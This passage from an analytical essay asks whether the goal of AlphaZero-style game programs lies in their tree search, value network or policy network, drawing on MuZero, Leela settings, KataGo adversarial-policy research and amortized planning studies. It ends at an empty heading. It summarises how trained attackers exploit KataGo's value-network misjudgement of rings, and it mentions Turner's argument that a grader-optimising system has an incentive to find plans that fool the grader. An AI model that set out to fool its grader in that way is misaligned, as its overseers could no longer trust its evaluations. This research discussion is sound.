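AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game is over. During play, the search uses the true result only when a simulation reaches a finished game. This happens often in endgames and near forced checkmates, but hardly ever in the opening, where every line of play ends far beyond the positions in the tree.

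Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero's search gives finished games no special treatment and always uses the network's value. It checks which moves are legal only at the root, so a simulation can continue past checkmate. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value after the game ends.

For MuZero, the convergence premise therefore means that search with unlimited simulations would find the best play in the learned model, which may not be the best play in chess. If the network returns +0.7 for the array of numbers that follows a checkmate, more searching will not correct that to +1. The true result affects MuZero's play only through what the network learned from it in training.

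How much this matters depends on how good the model is. MuZero's model works well in long Go searches. Across the Atari games, however, MuZero's scores rose until about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari.

### Reversing the result

An engineer could test whether the search adapts to changed payoffs by editing AlphaZero's simulator so that a player who gives checkmate loses, while leaving the network unchanged.

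In the earlier example, a sacrifice led to checkmate two plies later. Suppose now that the mating move is the player's only legal move at that point, so the search can't look for a move that doesn't give mate. With the example's original numbers, the third visit to the sacrifice still comes at simulation 59, but it now returns −1. The sacrifice gets only 6 of the 800 visits, and the engine correctly plays the quiet move. The raw policy would also play it, so we can't learn much from this result.

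A network that has already learned the sacrifice makes a better test. Let the sacrifice have a prior of 0.93, which is the share of visits it got in the original search, and let the value network return +0.9 both after the sacrifice and after the opponent's reply. The quiet move has a prior of 0.07 and still returns +0.1. The search then goes like this:

| Simulation | Move tried | Value returned | Sacrifice's average afterwards | Visits afterwards (quiet, sacrifice) |
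|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sacrifice | +0.9 | +0.90 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | sacrifice | +0.9 | +0.90 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | sacrifice | −1 | +0.27 | 0, 3 |
| 4 | sacrifice | −1 | −0.05 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | sacrifice | −1 | −0.37 | 0, 6 |
| 7 | quiet | +0.1 | −0.37 | 1, 6 |
| 17 | quiet | +0.1 | −0.53 | 9, 8 |
| 800 | quiet | +0.1 | −0.90 | 761, 39 |

The third simulation reaches the checkmate and returns the new result. The earlier +0.9 values briefly keep the sacrifice's average up, and its high prior keeps drawing visits to it, but the quiet move takes the lead at simulation 17. The raw policy, which has no access to the simulator's scoring, would keep playing the sacrifice and lose.

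Now suppose the checkmate is much further away, with so many alternatives along the way that no simulation reaches it. The edit to the simulator then has no effect on the search. Every simulation through the sacrifice returns +0.9, and the sacrifice gets 797 of the 800 visits. That +0.9 is a prediction about ordinary chess, where the attacking side usually goes on to give mate, so it is a very poor guide to the reversed game.

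In a full game with the reversed rule, AlphaZero would probably play good ordinary chess through the opening and middlegame, building up an attack, and start to avoid checkmate only when the search could reach it.

The engineer could also flip the sign of every value the network passes to the search. The search would then head for positions that are losing in ordinary chess from the first move. But it would play the reversed game imperfectly, because the network learned to predict the results of games in which both sides were trying to give mate, and its priors would still favour moves that are good in ordinary chess.

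MuZero's search has no rule for scoring finished games that someone could edit, so a change in the game's rules would require changing the network's outputs or retraining the network. This isn't quite the same as failing the test, because the search never receives the information it would need to adapt.

### Preferences that users can set in Leela

Leela's users routinely change what its search aims for, without touching the network's weights. AlphaZero and the early Leela networks counted a draw as half a win, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. This lets the search decide how much a draw is worth:

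value = W + d · D − L

W, D and L are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and d is the draw score. In ordinary chess d is 0. In Armageddon chess, where a draw counts as a win for Black, d is −1 for White.

Suppose White can choose between a safe move, with a 0.30 chance of winning, 0.65 of drawing and 0.05 of losing, and a sharp move, with chances of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. Under ordinary scoring, the safe move is worth 0.25 and the sharp one 0.05, so the search favours the safe move. Under Armageddon scoring, where a draw counts as a loss for White, the safe move is worth −0.40 and the sharp one −0.10, so the search favours the sharp move even though the network's predictions are the same.

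The developers added the draw score in March 2020, and it worked less well than they had hoped. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that it had little effect on which openings Leela chose. The team also trained networks in a test run that played only Armageddon games. They later concentrated on making the predicted chances of a draw more realistic, because a search needs accurate draw predictions to avoid draws.

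The 2023 release added a more elaborate setting called contempt. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as telling Leela that the opponent is, say, 400 Elo weaker and asking for the openings with the best winning chances against such a player (Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*). With contempt on, Leela plays more sharply, and it also plays reasonably when it starts the game without one of its knights.

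Contempt is closer to a change of belief than a change of goal. It adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to suit the two players' ratings, but a win is still worth the same. The draw score is a better example of giving the search a new goal because it changes what the outcomes are worth.

In Leela Chess Zero, the contempt setting changes the values used in the search but not the policy network, so users should let the search run for at least 10,000 nodes to get the intended result. The priors still favour the moves that suited the old preferences. According to the formula for the prior's influence, the penalty for departing from the priors has less than a third of the weight at 10,000 simulations that it has at 800.

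Leela's network can also have an output that predicts how many plies are left in the game (Haque, 2021, *Road to Perfection*). The search can use this prediction to prefer a quick win to a slow one, although both count as the same result.

These settings are probably the best practical evidence for the view that the search is the agent. One network can serve several different goals, and a few lines of hand-written code determine which one. But the settings also show that the search isn't tied to winning. It pursues whatever the values reward, and people decide what that is. The network's predictions also limit how well the settings work.

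### MuZero's model under new policies and new tasks

Giving MuZero a new goal raises a further problem, because its learned model may not cover that goal. The model only has to predict the right values for certain ways of playing, a property researchers call value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a model can be good enough for a limited set of policies and values but inadequate as a general model of the environment.

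In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how limited that set is. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, another 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

The model's predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse over longer stretches, even for the agent's own policy. They were worse still for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. This is a serious limitation for a search meant to discover better play, because the model may not rate good play highly when the search reaches it.

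He and colleagues then tested the search without the policy network's guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so the outcome depended only on the model. In the pole task this search worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. In the other two tasks it failed completely.

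If the policy network's priors only save time, as a cache does, the performance gap between searching with and without them should close as the number of simulations grows. With a perfect simulator, it tended to close, but with MuZero's learned model, it did not close quickly. In the pole task, He and colleagues found a likely reason. The priors kept the search among actions whose consequences the model predicted well, while a search without them reached states where the model was wrong. MuZero's policy network therefore seems to protect the search from the model's errors, which a cache does not do.

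The tasks were small, and MuZero's model of Go is evidently much better than the models in these experiments. The experiments also left out the value network, which the search normally relies on heavily. With both the policy and value networks included, the search did substantially better than the policy network alone in all three tasks.

An earlier study, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), came closer to changing the goal itself. It first tested MuZero on new levels of 16 video games, where the layout changed but the aim stayed largely the same. MuZero did well, averaging 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.36 for a similar agent with no model or tree search.

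New goals were much harder for MuZero. The team trained it on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object, and then gave it tasks with different rewards. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on the training tasks and 26.5% of the time on the new ones. The agent without a search succeeded 85.2% of the time on the training tasks and 6.8% on the new ones. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero's success rate on them rose to 94.1%.

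Anand and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that because the model learned from data about the old tasks, it may give too much weight to the features that mattered in them. They also tried to reconstruct the screen of one video game from MuZero's hidden states and found that the character's exact position was missing five steps ahead. If the model drops information that a goal depends on, the search can't pursue that goal.

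The drop from 97.6% to 26.5% is still weaker evidence against the search than it looks. Nobody wrote the new reward into MuZero's search the way a Leela user sets a draw score. MuZero had to infer the new task from only the last 15 frames. A fairer test would give the search the correct new rewards and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If MuZero still failed, the cause would be what the model had learned about the world, not an inability of the search to take on a new goal.

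## The argument that the value network holds the goal

In most positions, AlphaZero's search compares only the value network's estimates. The value network is therefore the natural alternative to the tree search as the place where the goal is.

### What Turner says about AlphaZero

The argument grew out of Turner's writing about reward. In 2022 Turner argued that a reward signal strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system needn't want the reward itself. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may keep doing so without any interest in the button that delivers the reward. The essay dealt mainly with programs that don't search. Turner added in a footnote that a tree search guided by a network probably wouldn't pursue reward either, and that the key factor was probably "what fraction of computation comes from runtime search".

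In the exchange with the commenter who called AlphaZero's network a cache, Turner wrote that training an evaluator on a signal and then searching with it doesn't mean that the whole program "directly optimizes for" that signal. The program might instead pursue a "historical reinforcement correlate", meaning something that accompanied the reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". Turner would accept that the reward was the target if a search over the real reward did most of the optimising.

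This wording is fairly cautious. Winning is itself on Turner's list, so the claim isn't that AlphaZero wants something other than to win, only that its training doesn't guarantee that it wants the reward. Turner also talks about the program as a whole and doesn't assign the goal to the value network. That takes a further argument:

1. The search has no preference between two outcomes until something scores them.
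2. In most positions no simulation reaches the end of the game, so the value network does the scoring.
3. In those positions, the program therefore prefers whatever the value network rates highly, even if it loses the game.

The Go program KataGo illustrates the first premise. Its search adds a smaller term for the expected score to the chance of winning, so unlike AlphaZero, it plays for a big win over a narrow one. The second premise always holds for MuZero, because its network scores even finished games, but it fails for AlphaZero in endgames and near forced checkmates.

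The conclusion needs some revision, because the search does not simply choose the move that leads to the highest-rated position. In the earlier sacrifice example, the value network rated the position after the sacrifice at −0.3 and the position after the quiet move at +0.1, but the search still chose the sacrifice. The search maximises an average of the ratings at the ends of its simulations, so the ratings of later positions can outweigh the network's initial rating. Testing whether the program follows the ratings or the real result requires positions where the network is wrong about nearly everything the search can reach.

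### Opponents trained to exploit KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, supplies such positions. It learned by self-play and chooses moves much as AlphaZero does. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left comes off the board.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker's own network started from random weights and learned only from its turns in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker's search drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network, whereas AlphaZero's search chooses them with its own network. The team began with early, weak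 versions of KataGo and moved to stronger versions and larger search budgets as the attacker improved.

When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. This was a fault in the policy network. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely, so the team trained a second attacker against the patched program.

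The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes in a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the original KataGo, the attacker used 600 simulations per move and won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 82% when KataGo used a million simulations and 72% at ten million, though the team played only 50 games at each of these two settings.

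The adversarial program loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

For most of a lost game, KataGo's value network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence. The prediction then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. This kind of case supports the argument because, for much of the game, we can predict KataGo's moves by assuming that it plays for high ratings from its value network, but not by assuming that it plays the moves that win.

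A rough calculation shows how ten million simulations can miss a danger that people easily avoid. Suppose the capture takes three accurate moves by the attacker, each with a prior of 0.01, and KataGo's replies in between are forced. Suppose also that the value network gives every position before the capture the same rating, and that untried moves start with that rating. The search then divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Of 4,096 simulations, about 41 go through the attacker's first move and none reaches the second. Of ten million, about 100,000 go through the first move, 1,000 through the second, and 10 reach the capture. Simulations that stop before the capture all return the network's original rating, so they cannot correct it.

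When the ratings are bad enough, a longer search can lead to a worse move. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver has identified the winning moves. The puzzles were not designed to fool KataGo. In one, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing move when it searched further. It gave the losing moves a high chance of winning too, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them from winning moves.

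### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had gone on much longer. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly.

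Training against a particular attacker worked well against that attacker, but newly trained ones got through every time. The table gives their results with the ring attack, including those of Wang and colleagues against the May 2023 network:

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
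| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Search does protect the program against some attacks. One new attacker beat the arms-race version in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but a similar attempt at 4,096 never won more than 4%. Another attack on the December 2023 network got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, without using a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 simulations but far fewer at high simulation counts.

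So the value network can be badly wrong about a whole class of positions, and the search will usually still choose moves based on its evaluations. This does not settle whether KataGo has a goal other than winning.

### A false belief or a different goal

A chess player who walks into a trap still wants to win. KataGo may likewise have the goal of winning and be wrong about who is ahead. Its moves in the lost games fit this explanation as well as they fit a preference for highly rated positions, or even a preference for rings of stones. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance always attributes goals and information together, and so can explain a bad move by changing either one.

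KataGo's developer, Wu, gives the most detailed account of the error in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. These totals stop at the ends of a group shaped like a chain or a tree, but in a ring they can keep circulating, so the network may count six liberties as twelve and evaluate a group close to capture as safe. Large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training provided few examples that would correct the method.

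Wu was more than 70% confident in this general explanation. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The differences became strong at layer 26 and were concentrated in a few channels. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The vision transformer also misjudged rings, which counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutional networks. The shortage of rings in self-play could explain both failures.

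These findings show what triggers the error, but they don't quite rule out a different goal. A program that valued rings for their own sake would also change its rating when someone broke the ring. Better evidence comes from the moment before the capture, when KataGo's predicted chance of winning collapses even though the ring is still on the board. Valuing rings would not explain why the program rates the whole game as lost at that point. Such a program would also presumably build rings in ordinary games, where they are very rare.

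Retraining is weaker evidence. KataGo's developers added new positions to its training without changing what the network had to predict, and within two months Wu saw dramatic shifts in its predictions for many ring positions. Adding positions in this way is what one would expect to correct a false belief, but new training data can also change a system's goals.

A direct test would offer the program a choice between an immediate, certain win that gives up the ring and a line that keeps the ring but leaves the game undecided. AlphaZero's design strongly favors the win. A finished win counts as +1 and the value network's output can't exceed +1, so no forecast can score higher than a win the search has found. If a program regularly turned down wins it had found to keep its rings, that would be good evidence of a goal other than winning.

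On the present evidence, KataGo has a false belief, so the claim that such programs pursue something other than winning loses its most striking example. But the argument's other claim survives, because the value network's ratings made the losing moves look better.

### How the forecast assumes the game will continue

A perfectly trained value network would predict the average result when AlphaZero plays both sides under training conditions, choosing moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, rather than the result of best play. In the sacrifice example, the search gives 93% of its visits to the winning sacrifice and 7% to a quiet move worth +0.1. The correct prediction is therefore 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.1 ≈ 0.94, although in a match the engine would always play the sacrifice and win.

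The gap can be much larger against an opponent who doesn't play like AlphaZero. Suppose the other side wins with one particular move and loses with any other, and AlphaZero would find that move in one game out of a hundred. The correct forecast for self-play is 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. Against an opponent who always finds the move, the result is −1. The error comes from applying an accurate forecast of self-play to a different opponent.

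Some of KataGo's trouble with rings could be of this kind, since the attackers play moves that rarely occur in self-play. But the network's predictions would probably not have shifted so much in training if they had matched the results of KataGo's own games from ring positions. Researchers could measure the two kinds of error by freezing the networks, having KataGo play both sides from ring positions, and comparing the results with the predictions.

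Turner's point about correlates of reward has a precise meaning here. When AlphaZero's search doesn't reach the end of a game, it maximises the expected result against a copy of itself. Doing so usually leads to winning, but the KataGo attackers were trained to find cases where it doesn't.

### A player that looks one ply ahead

The value network scores positions but doesn't choose moves. Hand-written code determines whether the program selects for high or low scores. A program written to lose could use the same network and choose the moves that lead to the lowest-scoring positions.

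The simplest player built from the network tries every legal move, rates each resulting position, and plays the move with the best rating:

move = argmax over a of −v(s_a)

Here s_a is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because it is now the opponent's turn. In the sacrifice example, this player plays the quiet move.

With a good value network, you could predict many of this player's moves by assuming that its goal is to win. The player also meets the structural definition of an optimizer, since it compares possible moves by an internal score. But it responds poorly to changed payoffs. If someone edited the rules so that checkmate loses, the player would adapt only when checkmate was one ply away, and only if its code scored finished games by the edited rules.

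A bare maximum is therefore enough to make an agent by the structural definition, but it contributes very little to the player's aim of winning. It makes the choice and sets whether the player prefers high or low predictions, while the value network determines whether the player aims at winning or at something else. If the network instead predicted how many pieces will remain on the board, the same line of code would pick the move with the lowest prediction, and the player would seek exchanges. If the network had random weights, the player's moves would have no sensible purpose.

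In a forum discussion of the original AlphaGo, one poster described the value network and the search as a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks actions for their predicted results. The policy network looked more like an "adaptation executor", which plays whatever is normal in such a position. Yet AlphaGo was much stronger with the policy network than without it, which raised the puzzle of why adding a habit should help if choosing by results works so well.

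Most of those who replied pointed to the computation saved. A Go board has 361 points, so rating every move may take hundreds of runs of the value network, while a single run of the policy network picks out the few worth examining. The poster instead argued that the value network makes errors, and that choosing the highest-rated move favors moves it overrates. In a losing position where the network's estimate is uncertain, a move that makes the loss harder to detect can get a better rating than one that improves the real chances of winning.

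The amount of computation required probably explains more of AlphaGo's gain, but the poster's worry is sound. Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the network's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest rating will then be about 0.2 too high on average. Turner has similarly argued that in AI designs where one part proposes plans and another grades them, a system that optimises for the grade has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader.

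Picking overrated moves doesn't show that a program wants high ratings. A shopper who wants the heaviest melon but has only a faulty scale will also tend to pick one that the scale overweighs. We could test what the shopper wants by offering a better scale. AlphaZero's search uses better estimates whenever it can, because it revises its first rating of a move after evaluating later positions and replaces forecasts with actual results where the game ends. The one-ply player keeps its first rating unless the move ends the game. The description "it pursues whatever its evaluator scores highly" therefore fits the one-ply player much better than AlphaZero.

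## Amortized planning and whether a stored plan has a goal

AlphaZero's policy network learned from the tree search's choices in earlier games, so even if it is an "adaptation executor", it holds the results of a great deal of planning. When the raw policy plays a winning sacrifice after one forward pass, no hand-written code compares moves, but a search did compare them during training. It is disputed whether such a network also acquires the search's goal.

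### Planning in advance

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. A direct optimizer works on the problem in front of it, as a tree search does when it explores the current position. An amortized optimizer starts with a large set of problems and good answers, fits a function to them, and applies that function to new problems. Collecting the answers is expensive, but the cost is spread over every later use. In symbols:

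direct: a*(s) = argmax over a of U(s,a)

amortized: φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(f_φ(s), a*(s)) ]

U(s,a) is how good action a is in situation s, and a direct optimizer computes it afresh each time. f_φ is a network with weights φ, L measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded answer a*(s), and E averages over the training situations. U affects the network only through the recorded answers.

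With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best action, while an amortized one finds the best fit to its training data. A policy network that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce the visit proportions of 800-simulation searches, including their mistakes.

Millidge describes AlphaGo as a hybrid with direct optimization at its core and amortized networks that make it efficient. In AlphaZero, the search also shapes the policy network, which learns from the search's results.

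### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed this loop independently of AlphaGo Zero and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. Each round trains a new network on the search's results, and that network then guides the next search. Unlike in AlphaZero, the network plays the practice games without a search, and the search only examines positions taken from those games.

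They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The first expert was a search with no network that ran 10,000 simulations per move, finishing each one with random moves to the end of the game. A network trained on about 400,000 positions and playing without search won 87 of 162 games against this expert. When the search used the network, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. With twice the simulations but no network, it won only 56%. Networks from later rounds comfortably outplayed the searches of earlier rounds.

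A stored plan therefore needn't be weaker than the planning that produced it. The network probably benefits from training on many searches, since a mistake made in only one search has little effect on what it learns.

Anthony and colleagues also compared training the network to copy the search's chosen move with training it to copy the search's visit proportions. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one that copied visit proportions was about 50 Elo stronger. A search divides its visits between two moves when they are almost equally good, so training on the proportions penalises the network only lightly for confusing them and teaches it something about which mistakes matter.

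Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of transfer in MuZero across eight tasks, from video games to small-board Go. They scored an untrained player as 0% and the full program as 100%. When MuZero chose its actions without search, it reached a median of 46.7% if it had learned from targets computed by looking only one step ahead, and 68.5% if a deeper search had supplied the targets.

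### What the policy network copies

As an earlier section explained, the search's visit proportions approach the probabilities that maximise average value minus a penalty for departing from the priors. That result comes from Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, who give the penalty this exact weight:

λ = c · √N / (n + N)

Here c is the constant from the selection rule, n is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. The penalty itself grows without limit as the probability of any move with a positive prior approaches zero, so no such move drops out entirely. The solution is

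π̄(a) = λ · π₀(a) / (α − Q(a))

where π₀(a) is the prior of move a, Q(a) is its average value in the search, and α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is also the selection score that all moves share at the solution, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* points out. The search keeps visiting the move with the highest score, which lowers that score, and so pushes the scores together.

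In the original sacrifice example, the priors are 0.85 for the quiet move and 0.15 for the sacrifice. After 800 simulations, λ is 0.053, and the average values are 0.1 for the quiet move and almost 1 for the sacrifice. The formula gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.95, while its share of the visits is 0.93. The visit share lags behind because it still counts the 56 visits to the quiet move, nearly all of them made before the search found the checkmate. Grill and colleagues list this delay as a weakness of AlphaZero, and their version, which uses π̄ directly, did better, particularly with few simulations.

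After 50 simulations, the search has not yet found the checkmate, and the quiet move has 96% of the visits. Training on that search would raise the move's prior above 0.85, strengthening the mistake.

So the policy network learns to copy its own earlier policy, shifted towards moves that the search valued more highly, rather than the best move as such. All the information about winning comes from differences in Q, so if every move had the same Q, the solution would be the prior itself and the network would have nothing to learn.

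Jenner and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the Leela network in the best-known look-ahead experiments learned from games in which an earlier network had guided the search. Its two outputs otherwise had the same training targets as AlphaZero's, as Sandmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. If this network inherited a goal, it did so from a search that used another network's values, which adds a step between the goal and the copy.

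### How far training can replace search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store the results of Stockfish's search in a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimated chances of winning, which would have taken about 24 years if the searches had run one at a time. The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

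That player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Stockfish with the training time limit reached 2713 against bots. The player completely solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). Memorizing the positions can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online blitz ratings run high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same family of networks against Stockfish and gave the 270-million-parameter version a rating of 2505 and a version half its size a rating of 2584.

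Later networks copied Leela instead of Stockfish. *Chessformer* (Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters, trained to play without search. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's released network of this type and found that it almost never misses a checkmate in one move but finds the whole solution to only 58% of checkmates in five, so a single forward pass replaces planning less reliably as the plan gets deeper.

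They also point out that training a network to copy a search doesn't quite prepare it to play without one. The visit proportions are only a rough guide to which move wins when no search follows, and the raw policy reaches positions that rarely occur in games played with search. They therefore trained the network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for results. Its rating rose by about 17 Elo, and it scored 52% against the original. So training directly on winning did little to improve a network that had only copied searches, although this training was short and included a penalty for straying from the original policy. A version trained further on puzzles alone solved more of them but lost about 258 Elo.

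In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) estimated how much training it takes to replace search in Hex by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and testing saved versions of them with different search sizes. On a 9×9 board, ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play. At that rate, replacing a 512-node search with a single node would take about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected the substitution to require much more computation, since a search only has to improve play in one position while training has to improve it in all of them.

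No such exchange rate between training and search is established for chess, but training can substitute for some search there too. The chess transformer ChessLFM gains about 310 Elo when it searches, but takes 30 times as long per move. Even with search, it loses by 50 to 70 Elo to two of the networks in *CHSM8*, which use one forward pass per move. Against Stockfish, ChessLFM with search gets the higher rating. Strong networks without search still play much worse than the full systems.

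### Whether a copy inherits the goal

One can argue from the network's training history that it has the goal of winning. The search gave the sacrifice the most visits because it led to checkmate, and training then changed the weights so that the network would give it a high probability. If the sacrifice had led to nothing, the search would have given it few visits and the network would have learned to give it a low probability. The same is true of millions of other positions. The goal of winning therefore explains the network's moves much as it explains the search's.

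The opposing argument is that the network has only habits. Millidge writes that amortized agents repeat and generalise behaviour that led to reward in the past, rather than pursuing reward when they act. All the optimization takes place during training. AlphaZero's policy network is trained less directly on reward than most, because it learns to match the search rather than to win.

Adam Shimi and Rohin Shah debated a version of this under Shimi's post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. Shimi had noticed that a standard reinforcement learning textbook compares model-based programs to goal-directed behaviour in animals, and model-free programs to habitual behaviour. Model-based programs learn partly from experience simulated with a model of their environment, while model-free programs learn only from direct experience. The textbook describes goal-directed behaviour as controlled by its consequences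 and habits as controlled by preceding stimuli. Shimi suggested that this distinction matched Shah's contrast between a noughts-and-crosses player that searches and one that reads its moves from a table.

Shah agreed that model-based programs are typically goal-directed, but thought that powerful model-free ones usually are too. Shah's examples, which "still seem fairly goal-directed", were AlphaZero without its tree search and two programs that play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. AlphaZero is an awkward example of a model-free program, since its training relied on a search with a perfect simulator. But the raw policy doesn't use that simulator when it plays, so it shows that a player can seem to pursue a goal without using an explicit model.

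Shah also gave the example of a program that solves mazes by always following the wall on its right. It has no model of the maze, yet it seemed somewhat goal-directed to Shah, even if a person had written the rule. In a maze whose walls are all connected, the program would still find the exit if someone moved it. Shah concluded that habit and goal-directedness are ends of a continuous spectrum, and agreed that failing to adapt to a changed environment makes a program less goal-directed.

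### A table of perfect moves

The lookup table of perfect moves is a hard case for the argument from history. If someone made the table by searching chess to the end, every entry is there because of the result it leads to, so the argument applies even better to the table than to the network. But it would apply equally to a printed copy that nobody ever plays from, and it seems wrong to say that such a copy has the goal of winning.

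The network's training history therefore explains where its moves came from and gives us good reason to expect more winning moves, but it doesn't show that the goal is now in the network.

The habit argument applies easily to the table, where each entry links a position to a fixed response, but less well to the network. The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues had about 57 training values for every parameter, too many to store individually, and nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. If the network has habits, they must be general enough to work in new positions.

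### A position unlike any in training

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well a chess network generalizes. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move, after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then had the network play in positions of this kind.

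On puzzles, the network chose Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time in the excluded kinds of position and 70.5% in familiar ones. On positions from ordinary games, it did so about 30% of the time in the excluded kinds and 56% in familiar ones. In the most extreme positions, White had up to four rooks and fifteen knights. About 90% of the network's moves there were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 14% were among its top ten. White often has dozens of legal moves in such a position, so this is probably little better than picking a legal move at random.

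The printed table has no entry for a player with fifteen knights, since promoting all eight pawns gives a player at most ten. A tree search needs only the rules to start comparing moves in such a position. The network falls between the two because it does more than recall stored answers but loses its skill far from its training data, as Millidge predicts for amortized systems in general.

Poor play in a bizarre position could still reflect a lack of skill rather than the lack of a goal. The network's failures in completely won positions are more telling. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so their network often rated several moves as equally good. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Choosing the slower line would be harmless if the player followed it to the end,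 but it keeps no record of its earlier choices and sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all looked certain to win.

This looks much more like habit than pursuit of a win. Each move was good by the network's ratings, but nothing ensured that the moves together would finish the game. This was partly because the labels recorded that a win existed but not how close it was. A copy can learn only what its training target records, and this target left out information needed to reach the goal.

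### A change of payoff the network cannot register

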